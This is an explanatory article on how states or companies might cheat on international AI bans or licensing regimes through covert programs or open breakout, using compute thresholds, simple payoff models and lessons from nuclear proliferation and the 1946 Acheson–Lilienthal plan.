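# Secret Development and Breakout under AI Bans and AI Licensing

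## Bans, licenses and the two ways of cheating

Secret development and breakout are the two main ways a state or company could cheat on an agreement that limits advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In secret development, the cheater hides the forbidden work. In breakout, the cheater openly switches its lawfully held computers and staff to forbidden work, hoping to finish before anyone can stop it.

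Proposed AI agreements would have governments either ban or license work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and above all on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). A common worry about a ban is that it would drive the work underground. With licensing, the worry is that a few approved developers would have most of what they need to break the rules quickly. No AI agreement of either kind exists to test these claims on, so the evidence has to come from secret nuclear and biological weapons programs, states that could have built nuclear weapons but did not, the smuggling of AI chips, and published designs for AI control.

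### Definitions

A prohibition, or ban, forbids everyone from developing AI above a stated limit. For example, a treaty might bar every member, including government laboratories, from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used in training measures the size of the training run. A limit in FLOP, or in FLOP per second, is called a compute threshold.

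Licensing lets approved developers do the restricted work under stated conditions and inspection. For example, a company might train a very large model after a regulator approves its plan, with inspectors in the data center during training.

A covert program is a forbidden program hidden from the other parties and from inspectors. For example, a ministry might buy smuggled chips through shell companies and run them in an unmarked warehouse. Breakout is the open use of lawfully held facilities, material or skills for forbidden work, usually as fast as possible. For example, a government might expel inspectors and, within days, start a forbidden training run on the chips they had been monitoring. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and obtaining the forbidden capability.

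Either kind of cheating can happen under either kind of rule. Countries under a ban would still own chips for ordinary AI services, which they could use for a breakout, and a firm that failed to get a license could still develop AI in secret. A licensee could also secretly do forbidden work inside a declared data center. This case has features of both kinds of cheating, but it belongs with covert programs because it fails once somebody notices.

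Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement differently, into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every newly made chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. The last two tasks deal with covert programs. The first covers both secret misuse of a declared site and open breakout, which need different remedies. A tamper-proof camera may catch secret misuse, but in a breakout it can only alert other countries that the breakout has begun. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort for a monitored site is complete shutdown, which they consider reliable because the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. Shutdown works against a disobedient customer but is not much use when the operator or its government is the one breaking out. They acknowledge that they do not model how rival states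 would check on each other, and their analysis ends at detection.

### Most proposals mix the two

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, four of which give compute thresholds. Those four are a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues on a "pause button" for computing power; the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which forbids training above a fairly low compute limit; *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three of the four forbid work above one threshold and require a license or monitoring above a lower one.

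| Proposal (all 2025) | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no threshold given |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitored) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) |

One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100e reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while 10²⁷ FLOP would keep 100,000 H100e busy for more than nine months. The word "ban" therefore means little without a threshold, since the strictest ban in the table starts at a run that a modest data center could do and the loosest starts at one a thousand times larger.

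The line can also be drawn by capability rather than by amount of computing. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of technology, wrote *Statement* in response to that September's debates at the United Nations. In it, Aguirre asked every country to require licenses before development and again before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI with little human direction). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly allows most members to run nuclear reactors under inspection but forbids them to build bombs.

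The legal channel is whatever restricted work an agreement lets its members do openly. The legal frontier is the most capable AI that anyone may lawfully build. In practice, choosing between a ban and a license mostly means deciding how much restricted work to allow and how capable lawful AI may be.

### When hiding pays

A simple model shows what a legal channel might change. Let C be the value of complying, W the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss if caught, and p the chance of being caught. An actor that cares only about expected value complies if

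C ≥ (1 − p)W − pL

The right-hand side is the expected payoff from cheating, averaging a gain of W if it goes unnoticed and a loss of L if it is noticed. Economists use much the same calculation for tax evasion.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let W = 100, L = 50 and p = 0.5. Cheating is then worth 50 − 25 = 25. An actor that gets 10 from complying will cheat, and one that gets 30 will comply.

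If the agreement licenses some advanced work, more chips change hands, more engineers have the relevant skills, and large training runs become ordinary, so a secret run stands out less. If this lowers p to 0.3, cheating is worth 70 − 15 = 55, and the actor with C = 30 now cheats. But a license also raises the legal frontier, and a secret model adds less if everyone may openly build AI that is nearly as good. If W falls to 40, cheating is worth 28 − 15 = 13, and the actor with C = 30 complies again.

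Solving for p gives the detection rate at which the actor is indifferent, (W − C)/(W + L). With C = 30, inspectors have to catch about 47% of cheats if W = 100, but only 11% if W = 40. On these numbers, shrinking the prize helps far more than any likely improvement in inspection.

That result is tentative because it assumes that W falls from 100 to 40. This assumption looks weakest for superintelligence. An actor that wants a decisive lead may care mostly about the last step beyond what its rivals have, and a high legal frontier leaves that step as valuable as before or makes it easier to take.

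The value of a license also deters cheating less than it might seem to, because a licensee that cheats in secret keeps the license's benefits until it is caught. Only the chance of losing the license deters it. In the opening example, if the licensee keeps the 30 from the license on top of the 100 from cheating, undetected cheating brings in 130. Cheating is then worth 65 − 25 = 40, more than the 30 from complying, so compliance fails where it held in the simple version.

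The value of W is also disputed. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, thinks no country has an interest in anyone building superintelligence, itself included, because nobody could control it. A government that believed this would put W below zero and comply even without inspections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from a different view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that AI can be built safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, which only makes sense if there is a large prize for being first. An agreement would have to hold among governments that disagree on this point, and p and L matter mainly for those that think there is such a prize.

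### When breaking out pays

In a breakout everyone soon knows, so p is close to 1. Put p = 1 into the inequality and cheating is worth −L, which suggests that nobody would ever do it. The trouble is that the inequality treats being caught as the end of the matter. Being caught halfway through a sprint ends nothing unless somebody can act in time. Breakout therefore needs a condition of its own:

Open cheating pays when breakout time is shorter than the time others need to respond.

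Response time includes noticing the violation, agreeing on what to do about it, and doing something that works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensee needs three months to get from its lawful model to a forbidden one. The other parties notice within a week, take two months to agree on sanctions, and wait two more months for the sanctions to take effect, which is more than a month too late. If the licensee had needed a year, they would have had time to spare. The same would be true if the licensee's chips stopped working within days unless an outside authority renewed their permission to run.

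The condition is rough. It assumes that the finished capability is worth having and hard to take away, and it ignores punishments heavy enough to deter cheating even if they come after the fact. But it does show why better monitoring is not enough. In the example above, faster detection shortens the response by a week, while politics and logistics still take up the other four months.

Raising the legal frontier may reduce the gain from a secret program, but it also brings every licensee closer to the forbidden line, with the chips and staff already in place. A frontier high enough to make hiding pointless might leave a licensee a few weeks from breakout. A low frontier makes breakout take longer, but it also gives members less to lose by leaving. Among the published designs, the MIRI draft treaty keeps the legal frontier low, whereas Plan A, from the scenario project AI 2040, lets development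 continue under supervision and has to account for a rival building in secret.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

No international ban on frontier AI is in force, and no international license.

In June, Miotti (2026) proposed in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would police their own territory and respond to outsiders' attempts with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti argues that this is feasible because one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Miotti also warns that within a few years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. The plan is at least coherent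 against covert programs, but it offers less against breakout, because export controls and sanctions do little in the short term to a data center that already has its chips.

According to Miotti, supporters of a ban include former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits, up to and including a ban. Miotti repeated the call for a ban in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *A Narrow Path*, of which Miotti is the lead author, would combine a ban with licenses at a lower scale, for training between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

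Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to slow it instead. The outline of November 2026 has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. This is close to licensing in the sense defined above, but through national law rather than a treaty. Evaluators with an employee's access would make it much harder for an American company to cheat in secret, but they could not see inside foreign programs. For those, Amodei relies on coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

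Even the domestic part has no clear path yet. American legislation on AI has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The Democrats who take over Congress in January may push a bill through, but the White House could resist it. For now, the United States has an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. That same month, at the United Nations, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

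The widest recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies. The list published a day later, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies. The Dutch version also includes "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the same passage in the Canadian version does not. Developers who signed promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build in ways to shut down their models during training and use. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signers share no risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI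 firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, so a covert program would have no limit to violate.

Britain hopes to go further in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact", and is seeking common international standards before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. The independent checks could one day become the inspection part of a licensing system, but none of the four guardrails limits how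 capable a system may be.

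## Why states pursue forbidden weapons, and which motives carry over to AI

In the inequality for covert programs, the gain from cheating (W) was an invented number. Real governments have valued forbidden weapons very differently, often for reasons that had little to do with war. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because many governments had to decide whether to build them and historians can now read some of their files.

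*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sorts the reasons into three models: security, domestic politics, and norms (shared beliefs about what a modern or important country does).

### Security, domestic politics and prestige

Under the security model, strong states build nuclear weapons because a rival has them or may soon get them, while weak states rely on a nuclear ally for protection. The Soviet Union fits this model well. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin reportedly told the leaders of the Soviet atomic program that "the balance has been destroyed" and demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time. Each new arsenal threatens another state, so the model explains later proliferation as a chain in which China armed against the United States, India against China, and Pakistan against India.

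A treaty helps with this motive by reassuring each state about its neighbors. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it prefers a region with no bombs to one where every state has them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets it hold back with some confidence that its neighbors are doing the same, or at least that it will get warning if one breaks out.

Sagan distrusts much of the evidence for the security model. Leaders who built a bomb have a strong incentive to say that national security required it, and scholars tend to start from the decision and search backwards for a threat that could explain it. India's 1974 test, for example, is weaker evidence for the model than the sequence of events suggests. India fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American intelligence thought in 1963 that India could test by 1967 or 1968, yet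 in the decade after China's test India ran no crash program and made no steady effort to get a nuclear guarantee from anyone else.

Indian officials argued for years over whether to build a bomb. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought it too expensive. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one, promising a bomb in 18 months and an arsenal of 50 for less than $21 million, an estimate that left out the cost of the reactors. Bhabha's successor opposed a bomb and stopped the preparations. After he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a test pressed Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who eventually agreed. The defense minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister two days before. The government was struggling with a recession and a rail strike at the time, and Gandhi's public support rose by a third in the month after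 the test.

Sagan concedes that nobody knows Gandhi's real reasons for the test. Still, a government that saw it mainly as a defense measure would surely have consulted its generals. On the domestic politics model, laboratories, parts of the military and politicians want the weapon for purposes of their own, and foreign threats help them win support for it. A treaty then matters mostly for its domestic effects. It creates officials whose careers depend on the treaty and brings inspectors into the state's own nuclear organizations, which strengthens opponents of the bomb.

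France is the example for norms and prestige. Its government started secret weapons research in December 1954 and paid for a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. That crisis is usually given as the reason for the French bomb. Seven other European countries, including West Germany and Sweden, could have built a bomb but didn't, though they faced much the same Soviet threat and had no better reason to trust American protection. Charles de Gaulle described the bomb as necessary for France to remain a great power. By the 1990s, a new nuclear state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea rather than Britain and France. This change in prestige, along with economic pressure, helped persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil.

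Some scholars think this understates the role of security. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. The dispute is partly about labels, since de Gaulle's wish for independence from the United States concerned both status and safety. Sagan claims only that each model explains some cases well and others badly. In practice, the remedies for these motives conflict. An American promise to use nuclear weapons first in defense of an ally may reassure the ally, but it also suggests to everyone else that great powers need nuclear weapons.

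### What the statistics can and cannot show

Case studies do not reveal how common each motive is. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, tried to find out with data on three stages along the road to a bomb: serious exploration, an active weapons program, and possession. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country reaches a stage in a given period if it has not reached it already. A common form is

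h = h₀ × e^(βx)

Here h₀ is the baseline risk, x is a factor such as the number of recent military disputes, and β is the strength of its effect. If β were 0.7, each extra dispute would roughly double the risk. They also used multinomial logit, which compares the odds of several outcomes at once.

Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and weak ties to the world economy. Development largely reflects a state's ability to build the weapons. The security model predicts the links with threats and missing guarantees. The link with weak economic ties suggests that countries with a lot of trade to lose are more careful.

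Jo and Gartzke (2006) defined two stages, having a weapons program and possessing weapons, in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*. With the stages separated, the reasons countries try can differ from the reasons they succeed. In the article itself, published in 2007, security concerns and technological capability predicted which countries had programs. NPT members were less likely to start one, but the treaty did not seem to have reduced proliferation worldwide.

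Those two findings are easy to reconcile if most of the countries that joined did not want a bomb anyway. Later research has not settled the matter. Of 13 studies of treaty membership, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS.

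The essay attributes the problem to the fact that countries choose whether to become members. One country signs because it never wanted a bomb and would like help with reactors. Another wants a bomb but signs under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hold it back. In a third, a new government regrets its predecessor's signature but is afraid to expel the inspectors. All three appear in the data as members without a bomb, and all three have reason to act as if they had never wanted one.

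Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, and compared members with very similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14% chance for members. CSIS considers this the most credible estimate so far and notes that only a large hidden factor could reverse it. But a government's desire for a bomb is an obvious candidate, because governments conceal it and no data set can include it.

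*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009) identifies further faults in statistical studies of proliferation. The start and end dates of weapons programs are ambiguous, few studies check whether their results hold under other plausible dates, and the studies omit important factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power. The statistics may therefore favor the security model partly because threats and alliances are easier to count than a laboratory director's ambitions. The effect of an AI treaty would be just as hard to judge. Governments with no frontier developers could sign first and comply while giving up almost nothing, so a long list of compliant members would be weak evidence that the treaty had restrained anyone.

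### Who hides, and how often it works

A state that wants a forbidden weapon must choose how to get it. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) describes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. A hedging state keeps the option of building a bomb but doesn't build one. *Seeking the Bomb* (Narang, 2022) divides hedging into three kinds and uses a short series of questions to predict which strategy a state will choose. A review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), lays out the questions: whether the state faces an acute threat, whether a great power formally protects it, whether there is agreement at home on getting a bomb, whether outsiders could stop it, and, if they could, whether some great power has reasons to let it go ahead.

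| Strategy | Who chooses it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | States with no acute threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | Threatened states with a great power's guarantee | Japan, Germany |
| Hard hedging | Threatened states with no guarantee and no agreement at home | Sweden, Switzerland |
| Sprinting | Determined states that outsiders cannot stop | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India |
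| Sheltered pursuit | Determined states that outsiders could stop, but that a great power finds useful | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | Determined states that outsiders could stop and nobody shelters | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

By Narang's count, which MIT News reported when the book came out, at least 29 countries made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 of them tried to build a bomb, and 10 succeeded. Six of the ten sprinted, three had shelter, and only South Africa hid. Most other countries that hid their programs were caught before they finished. Narang thinks Syria's secret reactor was within weeks of completion when Israel bombed it in 2007. Of the ten successful countries, only North Korea had joined the NPT before it built a bomb, and the other nine built theirs before the treaty existed or while they were outside it.

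The record of one success is poor partly because states hide when they are weak enough for others to stop, and such states would have had a hard time whatever they did. A state may also accept bad odds if being discovered would do it little harm. Narang told MIT News that leaders often expect to lose the program but not their hold on power, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, stayed in office for 17 years after losing the reactor. If p = 0.8, W = 100 and L = 10 in the earlier inequality, cheating is worth 20 − 8 = 12, so an actor that gets 10 from complying will cheat even though it expects to be caught four times out of five.

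Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had at least explored nuclear weapons, which leaves out most of the world. A more important limitation for AI is that the dismal record of hiding comes from countries far weaker than the United States and China. Both would be sprinters on Narang's scheme, because neither could safely stop the other by force. If one of them hid its program, it would do so to keep the rival bound by the agreement while it worked ahead. The weaker countries' record is a bad guide to how long a superpower could keep a secret, and the Soviet biological weapons program is a better one. The scheme carries over with little change to most other countries, which would have to hide unless the United States or China sheltered them.

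### When inspection is itself a danger

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman start by asking why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Such agreements would save them money, and arming against each other often leaves them roughly where they started.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection has to reveal enough to convince a rival that the state is complying, but that what it reveals may also help the rival attack. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to convince the rival would leave the state exposed, so no level of inspection suits both sides and both keep arming. They find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

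A state may therefore turn inspectors away even if it has nothing forbidden to hide. Its rival cannot tell whether the state is being cautious or hiding a violation, and may start its own program just in case.

How badly this affects AI depends on what inspectors need to see. For some checks, they need to know only where a declared site's chips are, how many there are and how heavily they are used. To check that a licensed training run keeps to its conditions, they may need to look at code, data or the model itself, which a rival would want to copy. Licensing therefore probably requires more exposure at declared sites than a ban does. But a ban requires someone to rule out undeclared sites, and a rival's military bases are an obvious place to search. Under either rule, an adversary could use a full list of a country's data centers to choose targets.

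### How the motives apply to frontier AI

Military advantage is also a motive for building forbidden AI, but AI favors secrecy more than nuclear weapons do. A bomb deters only if others know about it. South Africa, for example, planned to reveal its bombs if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to shock the United States into intervening. A covert AI program could give a state an advantage while still secret, for example by finding holes in an enemy's software or speeding up weapons research.

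The fear that a rival has a secret program carries over to AI almost unchanged. During the Second World War, no major power was sure that an atomic bomb was possible, but each knew that the others might be working on one. Sagan calls that fear the central impetus for the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programs. The Americans raced to beat Germany, which turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. An agreement can weaken this motive more than any other, because trustworthy inspection removes the reason for the fear, within the limits that Coe and Vaynman describe.

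The commercial motive for building frontier AI has almost no counterpart in nuclear weapons. Reactors earn money, and aid for civil nuclear power has helped some weapons programs, but the bombs themselves bring in no revenue. A frontier model can bring in revenue as soon as customers can use it. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company or ministry cannot advertise a model it is not supposed to have. It could still use the model internally, to design chips or trade in financial markets, or pass off the model's work as that of a lawful model. But the commercial motive should mostly push governments to demand a higher legal limit, or to leave an agreement openly, rather than to run a hidden program. This motive also provides the best argument for licensing, because a license lets an actor earn much of the money while complying.

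The desire for prestige also discourages secrecy. France gained status from a bomb that everyone knew about, and a secret AI model would bring none. The danger is that a licensing system with only a few members would become a club that other governments want to join, as the nuclear club was in the 1960s. A ban that binds every state would avoid this. Sagan suggested giving potential nuclear powers other sources of status, such as permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India on condition that they stay non-nuclear. Seats on the body that runs AI inspections might serve a similar purpose, though they seem less prestigious.

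Pressure from domestic laboratories may be stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. Bhabha had a government commission and optimistic cost estimates. AI developers have far more money, and governments depend on their experts to judge how dangerous the next system would be and how close foreign rivals are. Sagan traces part of India's test to a nuclear power industry that had run over budget and needed a new justification. An AI company with large debts and a disappointing product would have a similar reason to offer its services to the defense ministry. A strict ban would eventually shrink this lobby, whereas licensing would keep it rich and close to government. Licensing would also fund regulators with a stake in the rules, but the developers could probably outspend them.

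Firms' main motive is commercial, and it is strongest in a firm close to bankruptcy. Such a firm has little to lose from a fine, so L is small unless executives face prison. Firms also fear that a competitor is secretly past the limit. They have no spies or inspectors, but they can report the competitor to a regulator, which a government facing a foreign rival cannot do. Military advantage matters to a firm mainly when it has a government customer. Prestige can encourage or discourage secret development, because researchers enjoy working on the most capable systems, but secret work brings them no publications or fame.

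Every firm has a government that can send in the police to stop it, so of the strategies Narang describes, only hiding and shelter remain. Shelter is more worrying, because a firm with its government's quiet approval has little to fear from domestic inspectors.

### Whether fear of AI removes the motive to cheat

Building a nuclear weapon was never likely to kill the builder. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concludes, as Miotti does, that a government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. It adds that such a government would help enforce a ban because its leaders would fear for their own lives.

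On this account, people who expect cheating imagine a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. At those odds, building is worthwhile for any leader who considers extinction less than 19 times as bad as success is good, and some leaders might well take the gamble. If the odds were reversed, building would be worthwhile only for a leader who considers success more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad.

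The website also cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. That fear did not stop North Korea from building the forbidden weapons, so the example supports the argument only if building a superintelligence is as suicidal as starting a nuclear war, which is exactly what a cheating government would dispute.

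Critics also reply that fear lowers the limit states agree on, but each state would still like to be slightly past it. A toy model with invented numbers shows why. Let x be the capability of a state's best AI. That AI gives the state ordinary benefits worth 10x, plus 5 for each unit of lead over its rival, which loses the same amount. The most capable AI anywhere also imposes an expected loss of kx² on both states, where k measures how dangerous AI is.

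If both states stop at a cap c, neither has a lead and each gets 10c − kc². With k = 1, the best cap is 5 and each state gets 25, but a state that secretly goes to 6 gets 60 + 5 − 36 = 29. If AI is twice as dangerous (k = 2), the best cap falls to 2.5 and each state gets 12.5, but a state that secretly goes to 3 gets 30 + 2.5 − 18 = 14.5. A state still gains by cheating because it gets the whole benefit of the lead but bears only its own share of the added danger.

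The most that a state can gain by secretly exceeding the cap is (15 − 2kc)² / 4k, provided that 2kc is below 15.

| Situation | k, as the cheat sees it | Cap c | Largest gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree on the danger and choose the best cap | 1 | 5 | 6.25 |
| The same, with AI twice as dangerous | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| The cheat thinks AI half as dangerous as the cap assumes | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
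| The cap is much stricter than either side thinks best | 1 | 2 | 30.25 |

The critics are right that a temptation to cheat remains, but it is small among governments that share the same fear, and it shrinks as the fear grows. Even a modest risk of a modest penalty could outweigh it. Disagreement is a much bigger problem. A government that thinks AI is half as dangerous as the others do has eight times as much to gain from cheating. A cap that all the governments consider needlessly strict is also hard to keep, which is a reason for a higher legal frontier, at least among governments that judge the danger correctly.

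The toy model assumes that danger rises smoothly. If AI were safe up to some known threshold and fatal beyond it, both states would stop just short of the threshold and neither would gain by crossing it. Fear would then remove the motive to cheat, as the ban's supporters say. But nobody knows where such a threshold would be, so careful negotiators would leave a wide safety margin, and a state that cheated could tell itself that it was only using up some of that margin.

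Fear of AI can become a reason to build it when combined with fear of a rival. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, a government gains nothing by finishing first. But suppose a government thinks its own program has a 20% chance of killing everyone, its rival's has a 40% chance, and finishing first would stop the rival. Once it is more than 50% sure that the rival is cheating, building looks like the safer choice, even without counting any gain in power. The argument depends on the government believing that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, which it can easily come to believe.

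In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) argues that the incentive to break a treaty depends on alignment, meaning whether an AI's goals match human values. If superintelligence is possible and roughly aligned, breaking a treaty brings a tremendous advantage, and any treaty is vulnerable. Manheim proposes a broad public agreement that nobody may profit from breaking the treaty. An aligned AI that knew of the agreement might refuse to reward the people who broke a treaty to build it, and a misaligned AI would be a disaster for them anyway.

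This leaves an AI that obeys its makers regardless of what promises they broke. Manheim thinks such a system would be too untrustworthy for most actors to want. That seems optimistic, since a government that has spent years training its AI to follow orders may want perfect obedience.

The ban's supporters rely on enforcement as well as fear. *If Anyone Builds It* calls for monitoring and strict enforcement, by military force if necessary, and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers all believed that their survival depended on stopping superintelligence, even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to test them. The threat of force would make L very large for that leader. But the threat works only against countries that the coalition is able and willing to strike, and a leader of the United States or China who doubted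 the danger would be in a much stronger position.

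## From the 1946 plan for atomic control to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments first had to choose between a ban and a legal channel in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs and few experts expected that to last. That January, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control, and the committee passed the problem to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they completed in seven weeks, proposed banning national ownership of the dangerous plants and licensing the rest. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

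### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious plan they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb, leave mines and reactors in national hands, and send inspectors to check on them. Most of the steps toward producing nuclear power are also steps toward making a bomb, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would mostly see work whose legality depended on what the owner meant to do next.

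Inspection also had practical problems. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would be foreigners with special privileges, prying into industrial secrets and keeping track of scientists and perhaps even students. Americans would probably find this as obnoxious as anyone. Good engineers would not want such a dreary job, which the consultants compared to hunting for illegal alcohol in the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

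Barnard and colleagues thought national rivalry was a bigger problem than any of these. Each country would build up its lawful plants partly as a reserve for war and suspect its neighbors of doing the same. Some would start secret work out of suspicion alone. The same fear of a hidden rival drove the wartime bomb programs, and by the consultants' reasoning it would persist under an agreement that left the plants in national hands.

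### What the authority would own

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body under the United Nations that would own and run all dangerous atomic activities. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and building the weapon. Under this definition, only the authority would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it, and research atomic explosives, which it needed to do to know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

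The scheme relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, the other possible source of explosive material, is useless without some uranium to start with, so whoever controlled uranium also controlled all the later stages of production.

Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under license. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Research reactors would come next and, some years later, large power reactors. The authority would approve each reactor's design, lease out the fuel, and send engineers to advise the operators and inspect the plant on the same visit. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with other forms of the same element so that it could run a reactor but could not make an effective bomb until someone separated it again. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that took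 the fuel from one large power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. This early estimate of breakout time was their main reason for thinking that power reactors were safe to license.

Denaturing soon came under question. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, called its leading scientists together in April to judge how much safety denaturing offered. The idea turned out to work for uranium, and most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. It failed for plutonium, because the plutonium those reactors produce is usable in weapons. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as knowledge grew, but for plutonium they had drawn it in the wrong place from the start. A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness, because better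 training methods get more capability out of the same number of FLOP.

### Any national plant as a warning

International ownership had a great advantage for inspectors because they would not have to guess at motives. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is illegal, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", and the same applied to a national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor. Other countries would not have to wait for proof that anyone was making a bomb.

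The consultants thought that the whole chain from mine to bomb was too large to conceal, at least on a scale that threatened anyone. They did not claim that every violation would be detected, and a government might still hide one site by camouflaging it or putting it somewhere remote. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in.

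The 1946 plan also required warning signals to come early enough for other countries to act. Whether open cheating is worthwhile depends on the same comparison of breakout time with response time.

The worst case was a government seizing the authority's plants on its territory. Barnard and colleagues admitted that the authority could not defend them and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could use similar plants on theirs. They also wanted to keep stocks of bomb material small. These measures might well have deterred a surprise breakout, but spreading the plants also meant that if the agreement collapsed, several countries would be close to a bomb. Countries without plants would have to rely on a friendly country that had them, if there was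 one.

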